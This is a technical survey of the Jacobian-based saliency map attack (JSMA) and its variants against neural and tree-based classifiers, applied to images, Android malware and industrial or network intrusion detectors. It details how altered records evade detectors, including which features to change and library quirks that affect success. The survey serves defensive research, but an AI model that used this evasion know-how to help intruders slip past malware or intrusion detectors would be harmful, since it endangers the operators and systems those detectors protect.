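*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gave a simpler explanation for the slopes. A network that trains at T = 100 has its logits divided by 100, so it learns logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down. A top logit that would have led by 4 now leads by 400, and the slope of the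 softmax shrinks to roughly e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero, and a JSMA that works on probabilities can't use the slopes to choose which inputs to change. Papernot and colleagues had used the probability version against the distilled networks, although their original attack used logits.

Using logits avoids vanishing gradients but causes a different problem. JSMA weights all rival classes equally, so it will reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the pixel also raises the logit of a class the model is very unlikely to predict by 15. Such rejections harm the attack more when logits are larger.

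Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and taking slopes of the resulting probabilities. They also changed one pixel at a time and ranked pixels by α − β instead of α × |β|, which with probabilities amounts to picking the steepest slope. The modified attack reached its target in 96.4% of attempts on the distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average, and in 86% of attempts on an ordinary network, changing 45. They caution that the comparison isn't quite fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Still, the defence had hidden the slopes without making adversarial examples any rarer. The same can happen with an intrusion detector, so a failed JSMA is weak evidence of robustness unless the reason for the failure is known.

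Rey Wiyatno and Anqi Xu found in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* that the unrepaired logit version fooled a network distilled at T = 100 on every digit they tried, changing 37.1 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner had found that it failed. Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest of the nine wrong classes for each image, which may explain part of the difference.

### How far JSMA is from the smallest change

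In a longer study the same year, Carlini and Wagner built their own L0 attack and compared it with JSMA on ordinary networks. They took the JSMA code from CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, and ran it on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset with no limit on the number of changes. These are the average numbers of changes:

| Attack | Digits, easiest target | Digits, random target | Digits, hardest target | Photographs, random target |
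|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 13 |
| JSMA on logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 58 |
| JSMA on probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 | 110 |

The lowest success rate was 98%, for JSMA on logits with the hardest digits. When the target was random, JSMA changed roughly three to eight times as many features as the attack it was compared with. For the hardest digits it changed 180 pixels, which would have exceeded the original experiments' limit of 112.

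The excess comes from the way JSMA builds up its set of features. Suppose an attack has to raise the target's score by 1.0, and three features can help:

| Features changed | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.6 |
| B or C | 0.5 |
| A and B, or A and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | 1.3 |

A greedy search picks feature A first, then B, and still needs C, although B and C alone would have been enough. Feature A looks best on its own but partly duplicates the effect of the other two, and the search cannot drop it later because it never undoes a choice. Searching for pairs doesn't help here, because JSMA adds up the separate slopes and would still start with A and B.

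Carlini and Wagner's attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change and finding an adversarial example at a small L2 distance. It then multiplies each pixel's change by its slope to estimate how much the pixel contributed, resets the least useful pixel to its original value, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails to find an adversarial example. In the table above, removing A from the full set causes a drop of 0.3 and removing B or C causes a drop of 0.4, so the attack removes A first and keeps B and C. This search is also greedy and can miss the true minimum, but it estimates each feature's contribution with the others already in place.

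Carlini and Wagner's attack gave better results than their optimised JSMA but ran two to ten times slower. On ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, JSMA's search over pairs of pixels required too much computation to run. Carlini and Wagner therefore list its success there as 0%, without having measured it. They report that JSMA's success fell sharply without the pair search.

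Test results conflict on whether the attack is stronger with logits or probabilities. In the comparison above, it needed fewer changes with probabilities on digits, but fewer with logits on photographs. Wiyatno and Xu found probabilities far better on both. When the attack raised pixel values, it changed 17.9 pixels with probabilities and 52.0 with logits on digits, and 15.5 and 42.2 respectively on photographs. In the original digit experiments, logits had worked better.

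### Dropping the fixed target and direction

The original attack requires a target class and a choice of whether to raise or lower feature values. Wiyatno and Xu introduced a non-targeted version that needs no target class. It lowers the score of the true class and stops when the classifier predicts any other class. To do this, it swaps the two saliency maps, so it raises the features that the original attack would lower if the true class were its target.

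Their Maximal JSMA removes both requirements. In each round, it scores every pair of pixels for every class and both directions, then picks the highest score. It changes that pair to lower the classifier's output for the chosen class if that is the true class, or to raise it if it is any other class. Both pixels in a pair still move in the same direction. The attack keeps a record of earlier changes so that it doesn't raise a pixel and then lower it again.

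Wiyatno and Xu tested the versions on digits, photographs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. With θ = ±1, slopes from probabilities and networks distilled at T = 1, which behave like ordinary ones, every attack in this comparison succeeded at least 99.9% of the time:

| Attack | Pixels changed, digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, raising values | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
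| JSMA, lowering values | 16.9 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| Maximal JSMA | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |

Maximal JSMA changed the fewest pixels only on the digit images. However, the comparison favors ordinary JSMA, because its figures come from the best of nine targets, while Maximal JSMA finds its own target in a single run. The experiment supports the claim that Maximal JSMA is more convenient, but does not show that it generally needs fewer changes.

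The same study also measured the trade-off between the number and size of the changes. On digits, Wiyatno and Xu reduced θ from 1 to 0.1 and limited the change to any pixel to 0.5. Maximal JSMA then changed 31.5 pixels instead of 14.9, but the L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. Its success rate dropped from 100% to 98.2%.

Dropping the target class makes no difference for a detector with two classes. Being able to choose the direction of each change is still useful, because a pressure or voltage reading can usually increase or decrease.

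### Weighted and Taylor versions

Combey and colleagues changed the saliency map itself. Their weighted JSMA multiplies each rival's slope by that rival's current probability:

βᵢ = sum over the other classes k of Fₖ × ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ

The weighted map leaves the slope α of the target's logit unchanged. In the earlier three-class example, the pixel strengthened the likely "4" and suppressed only the unlikely "1". It now scores zero because β = 0.89 × 2 − 0.01 × 5 = 1.73, which is positive.

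The Taylor version also weights each slope by how far the feature can still move. When it raises values on a scale from 0 to 1, it multiplies each slope by 1 − xᵢ. A pixel at 0.9 with a slope of 3 can add about 0.3 to a score, while a pixel at 0.2 with a slope of 1 can add about 0.8. Taylor JSMA therefore ranks the second pixel higher, whereas ordinary JSMA ranks the first higher because its slope is larger.

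Combey and colleagues attacked every correctly classified test image with θ = 1 and at most 56 rounds. That meant a budget of 14.5% on digits and 3.7% on the photographs, which have more features:

| Attack | Success, digits | Features changed | Success, photographs | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
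| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

Fewer changes also meant less time. For the first 1,000 test digits, the Taylor version took 2,797 seconds and JSMA took 3,964.

The 87% success rate for ordinary JSMA is low compared with the 97% in the original experiments, so Combey and colleagues trained a second network of the same type to check it. The second network was slightly less accurate on test digits (98.94%, compared with 99.49% for the first), and JSMA succeeded against it in 96.7% of attempts on 1,000 images. Changing the network therefore made about as much difference as changing the attack, which is a reason for caution about any study that tests JSMA on a single model.

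The weighting does not change the attack on a two-class detector. When the target is "normal", the only other class is "attack", and its probability multiplies the β of every feature in the row by the same number, so the order of the features stays the same. The Taylor factor does change the order, because each reading has its own distance to the end of its range. Using it assumes that the attack will cover all of that distance, but a single step with a small θ covers only part of it.

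Combey and colleagues also tested transfer, on which most attacks against tree-based detectors depend. They trained a surrogate for a traffic-sign classifier by querying it for labels, attacked the surrogate, and fed the altered signs to the original classifier. JSMA normally stops as soon as the surrogate changes its answer. That leaves the input just past the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary may lie further on. They therefore made the attack use its whole budget every time. These are the results for the non-targeted versions on probabilities:

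| Features changed | Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | JSMA | 75.3% | 48.1% |
| 1% | Weighted | 77.1% | 44.8% |
| 1% | Taylor | 80.1% | 50.3% |
| 5% | JSMA | 98.5% | 76.3% |
| 5% | Weighted | 99% | 71.1% |
| 5% | Taylor | 100% | 77.2% |

The weighted attack did better than JSMA on the surrogate but worse on the target. Following the surrogate's gradients more closely doesn't help where the two models differ. These figures count any wrong sign as a success, and both models were neural networks, so transfer to a decision tree could be quite different.

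### Two libraries, two versions of JSMA

Most researchers do not write the attack themselves. They call a library and set two numbers, θ and γ, whose meaning depends on the library. CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) both change two features per round, but differ in almost everything else:

| | CleverHans | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | Logits | Probabilities |
| Choice of pair | Highest α × \|β\| | Two steepest slopes towards the target |
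| How often one feature can change | Once | Repeatedly, until it reaches the end of its range |
| What θ limits | The total change to a feature | The change per round |
| What γ limits | The number of rounds | The number of different features changed |
| Default values | θ = 1, γ = 1 | θ = 0.1, γ = 1 |

In *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, a user posting as HIT1180300227 noticed that the shortcut in ART never computes the slopes of the other classes. A developer agreed that the terms were missing and guessed that they might be small in many applications. The shortcut doesn't change the attack if the network outputs probabilities, because β then equals −α. If the network outputs logits, however, the shortcut ignores the condition on β and so runs a different attack. Even this simplified attack can greatly reduce accuracy, which fell from 90% to 20%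 when the user applied it to an intrusion detection system.

Because the two libraries have different rules for repeated changes, an attack with identical settings can fail in one and succeed in the other. In the four-feature detector from the worked example, the "attack" and "normal" logits are z/2 and −z/2. With θ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, an attack can change two features, and both libraries choose the inflow and the motor current. CleverHans raises each by 0.2, which lowers the attack probability from 0.85 to 0.70, and then stops because the limit allows only one round. ART raises the same two readings again and lowers the probability to 0.49, so the detector raises no alarm.

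Small tables cause trouble of their own. CleverHans allows ⌊number of features × γ / 2⌋ rounds. ART stops before any change that would take the number of altered features above ⌊number of features × γ⌋. With γ = 0.1 the limits are:

| Features in the table | Changed by CleverHans, at most | Changed by ART, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 | 5 |
| 128 | 12 | 12 |

With fewer than 20 features, both libraries return the original rows, and the detector's unchanged accuracy can be mistaken for robustness. The attack can change a pair of features only if γ is at least 2 divided by the number of features.

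CleverHans also changes the input when no pair qualifies. All scores are then zero, so the search for the maximum normally returns the first entry in the table of pairs, which is the first feature paired with itself. The code moves that feature by 2θ, whether or not this helps. For example, no pair can qualify if the "normal" logit of the four-feature detector is fixed at 0. CleverHans then raises the number of commands from 0.6 to 1.0, which increases the attack probability from 0.85 to 0.95.

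The same code mishandles a negative θ. It correctly selects features that would help the attacker if they decreased, but then subtracts θ from them, which increases them because θ is negative. In this case the code enforces only the lower limit of the range, so a rescaled reading can end up above 1. ART handles negative steps correctly.

Both libraries choose a wrong class at random if the user names no target. A two-class detector has only one wrong class to choose, so JSMA pushes every row across the boundary. It pushes detected attacks towards "normal", as an intruder would want, but it also turns normal rows into false alarms and makes the detector flag attacks it had missed. A researcher who wants to measure evasion needs to set the target to "normal" and look only at the attack rows.

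### Sparse attacks on large images today

Gao and colleagues attribute JSMA's disuse solely to its computational demands. Their FastJSMA replaces the full Jacobian with two gradients, one used to lower the current class's output and the other to raise the outputs of the alternatives. It adds them into a single score per pixel, so it doesn't need to search over pairs of pixels. It also tries a few of the most likely wrong classes in turn and keeps the first that works.

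They compared it with older versions on a standard image network, changing 8 pixels in small photographs and 196 in large ones:

| Attack | Success on CIFAR-10 | Time per image | Success on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 0.003 ms | 2.97% |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11.8 ms | Out of memory |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8.6 ms | Out of memory |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 0.34 ms | 54.89% |

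FastJSMA is about 35 times faster than JSMA on CIFAR-10 with the same success rate, and it runs on ImageNet in about 8 milliseconds per image. The weighted version is still the stronger attack where it can run. FastJSMA was compared only with older forms of JSMA and random choice, so the results show that the approach can now handle large images, but not that it competes with other sparse attacks. Carlini and Wagner's figures also suggest that heavy computation was not JSMA's only weakness, because it changed several times more features than necessary even on small images.

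Industrial datasets have few enough features for JSMA to search them in pairs, so its speed matters less there than its tendency to change more features than necessary. If JSMA has to falsify 12 readings to evade a detector, an intruder with a better search method might need to falsify only four.

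## Network intrusion records and other tabular data

An attack on an image can give any pixel any brightness, and the result is still an image. In tabular data, many columns hold only yes or no, or only whole numbers, and some are calculated from other columns. An attack that changes these columns as freely as pixels can produce a row that no real network or machine could have generated.

### Android apps and features that can only be added

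Grosse and colleagues, whose two-class version of JSMA appears earlier in this report, studied the simplest case, in which every feature is either yes or no. They used DREBIN, a public dataset that describes 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious Android apps by 545,333 features, such as whether an app requests access to the camera or contains a particular web address.

Two rules keep the altered malware working. The attack may add features but never remove them, because deleting a permission or a function call could break the program. The added features must also be entries in the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, because an extra line there does not interfere with the code. This leaves about 234,000 features to choose from. If none of them has a positive slope towards "benign", the algorithm stops and reports failure. The original JSMA had no rule for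 this case.

Every change is a full step from 0 to 1, but JSMA chooses features by their slopes, which describe the effect of a tiny change. Suppose adding feature A raises the score for "benign" at a rate of 3, but only over the first fifth of the step, after which a hidden unit switches off. The full step then raises the score by 0.6. Adding feature B, which has a steady slope of 1, would raise it by 1.0, but the attack picks A because its initial slope is steeper.

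Grosse and colleagues set the limit at 20 additions because an average malicious app with that many additions still has a normal number of features. Twenty is only 0.004% of all features, but the average malicious app has just 62 of them, so 20 more make it about a third larger. When most of a row is zeros, the share of all columns changed is a poor measure of how different the altered row looks.

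The attack added an average of 10.5 to 17.8 features, depending on the network. The mix of training data mattered as much as the network's design. One small network misclassified 56% of the altered malware as benign when 40% of each training batch was malicious, and 84% when 50% was.

Grosse and colleagues also tried to protect the detector by giving it fewer features, but this mostly backfired. When they trained it only on manifest entries, which the attacker could add to, the evasion rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. A plant operator could similarly conclude that a detector is harder to evade if the intruder can't alter some of its inputs.

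*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) later tested the same attack on two sets of apps, allowing up to 25 additions. The attack evaded the detector in 33% of attempts on one version of the DREBIN data and in all attempts on the other dataset, where it needed 13.6 additions on average. On DREBIN, accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%, although the miss rate rose from 1% to 19%.

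### Connection records

Most studies of JSMA on network traffic use NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a dataset captured in 1998. Each row summarises one connection between two computers, including the protocol, service, duration and number of bytes, along with counts and rates calculated over recent connections. The attacks include floods of traffic, scans and break-ins. The traffic is badly out of date, but researchers keep using the dataset so they can compare their results with earlier ones.

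Maria Rigaki's master's thesis, *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers* (2017), is an early example of JSMA applied to network intrusion records. Rigaki assumed no knowledge of the target classifier, so records altered to fool another model had to fool the target too. They lowered the accuracy of several well-known classifiers by 5% to 28%, with changes to 6.25% of the columns, or seven or eight in a row of about 120. Accuracy covers both normal and malicious records, so these figures do not measure how many attacks escaped detection.

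In *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, Wang (2018) used the same records to study attacks on a neural network intrusion detector. Wang confirmed that the leading attacks on image classifiers also work against such a detector and examined the role of each feature.

The most detailed numbers come from Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, a doctoral thesis that reprints an experiment first published with colleagues in 2022. It compares seven attacks on NSL-KDD and two newer datasets, UNSW-NB15 from 2015 and CIDDS-001 from 2017. Merzouk turned each category into a yes-or-no column of its own, rescaled all columns to run from 0 to 1, and trained a network with two hidden layers to separate normal from malicious traffic. The attacks, which came from the ART library, then altered only the malicious records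 in the test set:

| | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | CIDDS-001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns, approximately | 121 | 196 | 35 |
| Attacks detected before | 74.20% | 88.01% | 99.52% |
| Attacks detected after JSMA | 25.79% | 11.99% | 0.47% |
| Columns JSMA changed, on average | 2.32 | 2.17 | 2.01 |
| Largest change to a column, on average | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

JSMA needed to change only about two columns. If Merzouk kept ART's default step of 0.1, the figures for CIDDS-001 suggest that one round was nearly always enough.

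The attack was even more effective than the detection rates suggest. Merzouk noticed that FGSM and JSMA left almost identical detection rates on each dataset, and that on UNSW-NB15 they succeeded on the same records. Merzouk gives no clear explanation, but one can be inferred from the table. On each dataset, the detection rates before and after the attack add up to 100%, to within 0.01 percentage points. This happens when an attack reverses every classification, as JSMA does on a two-class detector if the user specifies no target. The 25.79% of records still detected on NSL-KDD would then be those the detector had missed before they were altered, so an intruder would have had no reason to alter them. Among records that the detector had originally caught, the evasion rate is close to 100% on all three datasets.

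On UNSW-NB15, Merzouk also counted how often the attack used each feature:

| Feature | Altered records in which JSMA changed it |
|---|---|
| Recent connections between the same two addresses | 88% |
| Protocol | 57% |
| Delay between a connection request and the reply | 45% |
| Average size of the packets sent back | 8% |

The first choice makes sense because floods and scans involve many connections between the same two machines. The others are harder to carry out because the delay depends largely on the computer at the other end and because a protocol is a category, which an intruder cannot change by a tenth.

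### One altered record

An invented record shows what can go wrong. It describes a connection that uses TCP, one of three possible protocols, and the column for recent connections runs from 0 to 511. JSMA takes one step of 0.1 on two columns, UDP and the number of connections:

| Column | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 1 | 1 |
| UDP | 0 | 0.1 |
| ICMP | 0 | 0 |
| Connections in the past two seconds | 20 | 71.1 |
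| Of these, to the same service | 15 | 15 |
| Share to the same service | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The altered record marks the connection as TCP but also has a value of 0.1 for UDP. Its connection count, 71.1, is not a whole number. The last column is also wrong, because 15 out of 71.1 is 0.21.

Rounding doesn't solve this. Rounding the UDP value back to 0 removes half of the attack. Setting UDP to 1 and TCP to 0 would give a valid record, but an intrusion that depends on a TCP connection may not work over UDP. The original JSMA also could not make that swap, because it cannot raise one value and lower another in the same run.

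To raise the count to 71, the intruder must open 51 more connections. The share falls to 0.21 if these all go to other services, and rises to 0.93 (66 out of 71) if they all go to the same service. Neither value matches the 0.75 in the row that fooled the detector, so the intruder has to run the detector again on the corrected row, and the detector may well raise the alarm.

How much this matters depends on where the intruder can interfere. An intruder who can only send traffic has no direct control over the columns, because the defender's software calculates them from the packets and never puts a fractional value in a protocol column. An intruder who can edit the table can write any value, but checking that exactly one protocol column equals 1 would expose the record above. Falsifying sensor readings in a plant is closer to editing the table, although the physics of the process adds further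 limits.

### How many altered records are impossible

Merzouk checked every altered record for three kinds of fault: a value outside the range seen in the original test data, a fraction in a yes-or-no column, and membership of two categories at once. All of FGSM's records had all three. JSMA did much better, as did Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack:

| Attack | Fault | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | CIDDS-001 |
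|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Outside the range | 0.01% | 6.52% | 0% |
| JSMA | Fraction for yes or no | 31.93% | 68.32% | 0.67% |
| JSMA | Two categories at once | 31.02% | 68.32% | 0.67% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | Outside the range | 70.27% | 32.77% | 0.43% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | Fraction for yes or no | 58.01% | 15.19% | 99.74% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | Two categories at once | 0.24% | 0.02% | 0.48% |

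The second and third rows for JSMA are almost identical, probably because they count the same records. A single small change to an unused protocol column causes both faults.

Out-of-range values are the easiest fault to prevent, and their frequency here is partly due to Merzouk's deliberate choice to run the attacks without clipping. FGSM produced a connection that lasted −22 seconds, and Carlini and Wagner's attack set a packet's time-to-live, which cannot exceed 255, to 474.

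The counts leave out the hardest fault, columns that contradict each other. Merzouk lists checking for this as a fourth test and suggests using a table of correlations to find related columns, but did not count the violations. A record with 71 connections and a share of 0.75 would pass. The true proportion of impossible records is at least as high as the table shows, and could be much higher.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, similarly found that up to 80.3% of adversarial examples were invalid on traffic from internet-connected devices. They argue that earlier studies therefore overstated the danger.

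### Building the rules into JSMA

Another approach is to make the attack obey the rules while it searches. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) changes JSMA in two ways to do this.

The first change lets the attack either raise or lower each feature. In every round, it uses both of the original saliency maps, for raising and for lowering, and takes the highest score from either. Sheatsley and colleagues call this version Adaptive JSMA and report that the change alone improved the success rate.

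The four-feature detector from the worked example shows why. Its logit for "attack" starts at 1.75, with weights of 3 for commands, −4 for inflow, 1 for level and −0.5 for motor current. If the intruder cannot tamper with the inflow sensor, an attack that only raises values can use only the motor current, which lowers the logit to 1.50 at best. The adaptive version can also lower the reported number of commands. Three steps of 0.2 take that number from 0.6 to 0 and the logit to −0.05, so the detector classifies the record as normal. But an altered record can follow every formatting rule and still describe an impossible intrusion, in this case one that consists of sending commands but has a command count of zero.

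The second change adds rules about which values can occur together. Sheatsley and colleagues call a feature "primary" if its value limits what other features can be. In network traffic the protocol is primary, since it determines which services and packet flags are possible. Each rule has the form

if xₖ is set, then x₁ ∈ Y₁ and x₂ ∈ Y₂ and … and xₙ ∈ Yₙ

where k is the primary feature and each Y is the set of values allowed for another feature. If the connection uses TCP, for example, the port must be a number from 1 to 65,535.

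The researchers picked the primary features by hand, and a program learned the rest from the training data. The attack may combine a primary feature with another feature only if the two appear together in at least one training record. When JSMA selects a new protocol, the program switches the old one off and removes from the search every feature that never occurs with the new one.

As Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge, these rules forbid legal combinations that happen to be missing from the data. They also allow some impossible records, because each rule limits one feature at a time, given the protocol, and cannot express that one column equals a second divided by a third. The record with 71 connections and a share of 0.75 would pass here too.

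### Do the rules protect the detector?

Under such rules, the attacks by Sheatsley and colleagues succeeded more than 95% of the time on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, about as often as on images. The researchers had expected the rules to make an attacker do worse. Other types of models, trained on similar data, misclassified up to 93% of the records made with Adaptive JSMA.

They also built an attack that computes a single set of changes in advance and applies it to many records, so an intruder would not have to calculate anything during the intrusion. The attack transferred up to 100% of the time. In the harshest test, the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features and still succeeded in about half the attempts. They concluded that constraints do not appear to make a detector robust.

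A year later, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, 2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that constraints make valid adversarial examples far harder to produce. Sheatsley also learned the constraints from data, and tested them on network intrusions and phishing. Up to 82% of the examples from leading attacks violated the constraints, and enforcing the constraints raised the models' accuracy by up to 34%.

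The two findings are compatible. If 82% of an ordinary attack's output is invalid, a defender who discards impossible records gains a lot against that attack. A search restricted to valid records can still succeed, and the 2020 attacks are evidence that it often does. The disagreement is about how much the rules should cover. The 95% success rate holds for rules that ignore arithmetic between columns, so it is probably too high for an intruder who has to send real packets. The 34% gain is the largest in the study and is not typical.

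The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) describes several experiments that fall between these positions because they limited what the attacker could change. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes only to features that depend on timing, and evaded neural-network detectors in up to 35.7% of attempts. Zhong and colleagues identified by hand the features an attacker could alter. A generative network that changed only those features cut the detection rate of the Kitsune system from 0.998 to nearly zero. Apruzzese and colleagues used constraints as a defence. Their system narrows the range of records an attacker can use to avoid detection, and it roughly halved the success of evasion attacks on botnet detectors.

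Debicha tested whether such attacks still work when the altered features have to be turned into real traffic, and also found that evasion remains possible, though harder. The evidence as a whole supports checking records for validity, which takes little effort and stops the cruder attacks, but not relying on those checks alone, because an attacker who knows the rules can search for evasive records that satisfy them.

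### Where JSMA suits a table and where it doesn't

JSMA is attractive for tabular data mainly because it changes few features in each row. *Adversarial ML Attack on Self Organizing Cellular Networks* (2019) tested JSMA and FGSM on a detector of mobile network faults that used 25 features. JSMA changed six features and FGSM changed 22, yet JSMA reduced the detector's accuracy more. Adversarial training also helped less against JSMA.

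JSMA produces a short list of changes that an engineer can read. Most dropped connections in the mobile network came from faults in the links between its parts, and JSMA mostly attacked features that closely resembled the signs of those faults. The detector had apparently learned the pattern that the engineers knew. A defender can also use the list to decide which inputs to protect. The 2021 survey describes a similar idea that McCarthy and colleagues tested with FGSM. They removed the features that the attack had changed most and retrained the detector, which then labelled 86.86% of the altered records correctly, with no loss on ordinary ones. However, an attacker could run the attack again on the new detector and find other weak features.

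The budget is also useful because it lets a researcher ask what an intruder could achieve by falsifying, say, four fields. But a study still needs an explicit list of the features the intruder can change, such as the manifest entries in the Android experiment.

A single step size, θ, works poorly for columns that measure different things. Suppose the largest transfer in a dataset is 1 gigabyte. A step of 0.1 then adds 100 megabytes to a record that may have held only 300 bytes. The same step adds 51 connections to a count that runs to 511, and changes a yes-or-no value from 0 to 0.1. With θ = 1 the yes-or-no columns stay valid, but every numeric column that the attack raises jumps to its highest value in the data. A separate step size for each column would solve this part of the problem, but the standard software applies one θ to all of them.

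JSMA also does not account for dependencies between columns. It scores each feature by its own slope, as if the rest of the row could stay the same. In the invented record, raising the number of connections inevitably changes the share too. If that second change pushes the detector back towards "attack", the step could have almost no real effect, even though the count had the steepest slope in the table.

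A more basic obstacle is that JSMA needs gradients, which, as *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) notes, random forests and J48, a common decision-tree program, don't provide. Attacks on trees therefore depend on transfer, and results vary widely. In one comparison of about a dozen types of classifier in the 2021 survey, JSMA cut a decision tree's performance by 83%, nearly as much as it cut that of the neural networks, but a naive Bayes classifier lost only 2%. In another comparison, by Pacheco and Sun, JSMA was the weakest of three attacks on both datasets, and random forests resisted best. Support vector machines, which draw a single boundary between the classes, were among the most robust models in the first comparison and the least robust in the second.

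*Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) generates adversarial records without gradients, using genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization. Both methods create many variants of a record, keep those that come closest to fooling the detector, and vary them again. They need only the detector's outputs, so they work on decision trees, and a program can discard impossible variants as it runs. However, they require many queries, and an intruder who sends thousands of test records to a plant's detector is likely to attract attention. The intruder may also be unable to see the detector's outputs.

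JSMA compares better with other gradient-based attacks on tabular data than on images, where Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack clearly beat it. In Merzouk's comparison, the L0 attack changed fewer columns than JSMA on UNSW-NB15 (1.17 against 2.17) and CIDDS-001 (1.10 against 2.01), but more on NSL-KDD (3.74 against 2.32). The L0 attack also made larger changes on all three datasets, and on CIDDS-001 the detector caught 9% of its records, compared with 0.47% of JSMA's.

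The attacks rank differently again when compared by how many impossible records they produce. On NSL-KDD, at least 70% of the records from Carlini and Wagner's attack were impossible, compared with at least 32% of JSMA's. On CIDDS-001, almost all of the Carlini and Wagner records and almost none of JSMA's were impossible, at least by the three tests that Merzouk counted. On UNSW-NB15, JSMA produced more impossible records, at least 68% compared with 33%, because it so often changed the protocol.

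## The 2020 power-grid study of decision trees and random forests

In 2020, Anthi and colleagues posted a preprint on how adversarial attacks, and a defence against them, affect supervised detectors in industrial control systems. They believed it was the first such study. They used JSMA to generate adversarial examples against a neural network, then used those examples to attack a random forest and a J48 decision tree. In 2021, they published a revised version in the *Journal of Information Security and Applications*, in which they used a different test set and reported much smaller effects.

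### A miniature grid

The data come from a scaled-down power grid built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It has two generators, two transmission lines and four circuit breakers. Each breaker has its own relay, a device that opens ("trips") the breaker when it detects a fault on the line. The relays respond the same way to real and faked faults, so false readings can cut off a line just as a short circuit would. Operators can also trip the breakers by hand, for example before maintenance.

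A measurement unit at each relay records 29 values, using a shared clock:

- 12 angles and magnitudes of the voltage and current in the three phases of the line
- 12 angles and magnitudes of the "sequence components", which restate the same three phases in a form that makes imbalances easy to see
- the frequency and its rate of change
- the apparent impedance (roughly, voltage divided by current) and its angle
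- a status flag

Four units make 116 columns. The other 12 come from relay logs, control-panel logs and alerts from Snort, a program that watches network traffic.

According to the maintainers' download page, *ics data sets*, Uttam Adhikari, Shengyi Pan and Tommy Morris created the data with two Oak Ridge researchers. An early study by the same group, *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination*, explains the purpose. Operators have to judge what caused a disturbance, and attackers try to disguise their work as something natural. The detector's task is therefore harder than spotting anything unusual, because most of the "normal" scenarios are disturbances too. *Real-Time Power System Event Detection* (2022) lists 37 scenarios:

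| Type of event | Scenarios | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | 1 | Benign |
| Short circuit | 6 | Benign |
| Line maintenance | 2 | Benign |
| False command that opens a breaker | 6 | Attack |
| Changed settings that stop a relay from tripping | 16 | Attack |
| False data that imitate a fault | 6 | Attack |

Anthi and colleagues list short circuits and line maintenance among five attack scenarios, but *CRUPL* (2025), a later detection study, treats both as natural events. Anthi and colleagues' mistake seems to affect only their description, because their counts of 55,663 malicious and 22,714 benign records exactly match the totals that Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba (2026) give for the standard labels in *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids*.

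The dataset is still in wide use, as *PTMTD* (2026) notes, so its quirks matter beyond this one study.

### From a neural network to the trees

Anthi and colleagues assigned about 60% of the records to training and 40% to testing, and report that they did so at random. They first compared seven classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. The random forest reached a weighted F1 of 0.93, followed by J48 at 0.87 and a Bayesian network at 0.63. The researchers stopped two slower methods that had not finished training after about two days.

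They then attacked the two best models:

1. They took a trained neural network as the surrogate.
2. They ran the CleverHans version of JSMA against the surrogate, altering every malicious record in the test set.
3. They put the altered records back together with the unaltered benign ones.
4. They gave the combined set to the random forest and J48.
5. They repeated this for many combinations of θ and γ.

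The step size can affect whether an altered record transfers. Suppose that a tree labels a record "normal" only if some rescaled current is between 0.5 and 0.7, while the surrogate only requires the current to be above 0.45. If the current starts at 0.4, a step of 0.2 takes it to 0.6, which fools both models. A step of 0.5 takes it to 0.9, which fools the surrogate but not the tree. A larger change can therefore work less well, and the best step size for the attacker depends on thresholds that the attacker cannot see.

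Neither version of the study gives the surrogate's architecture or accuracy, so its failed transfers are weak evidence about the trees. The study also didn't compare JSMA with random changes of the same size, which would have shown how much of the damage came from JSMA's choice of features.

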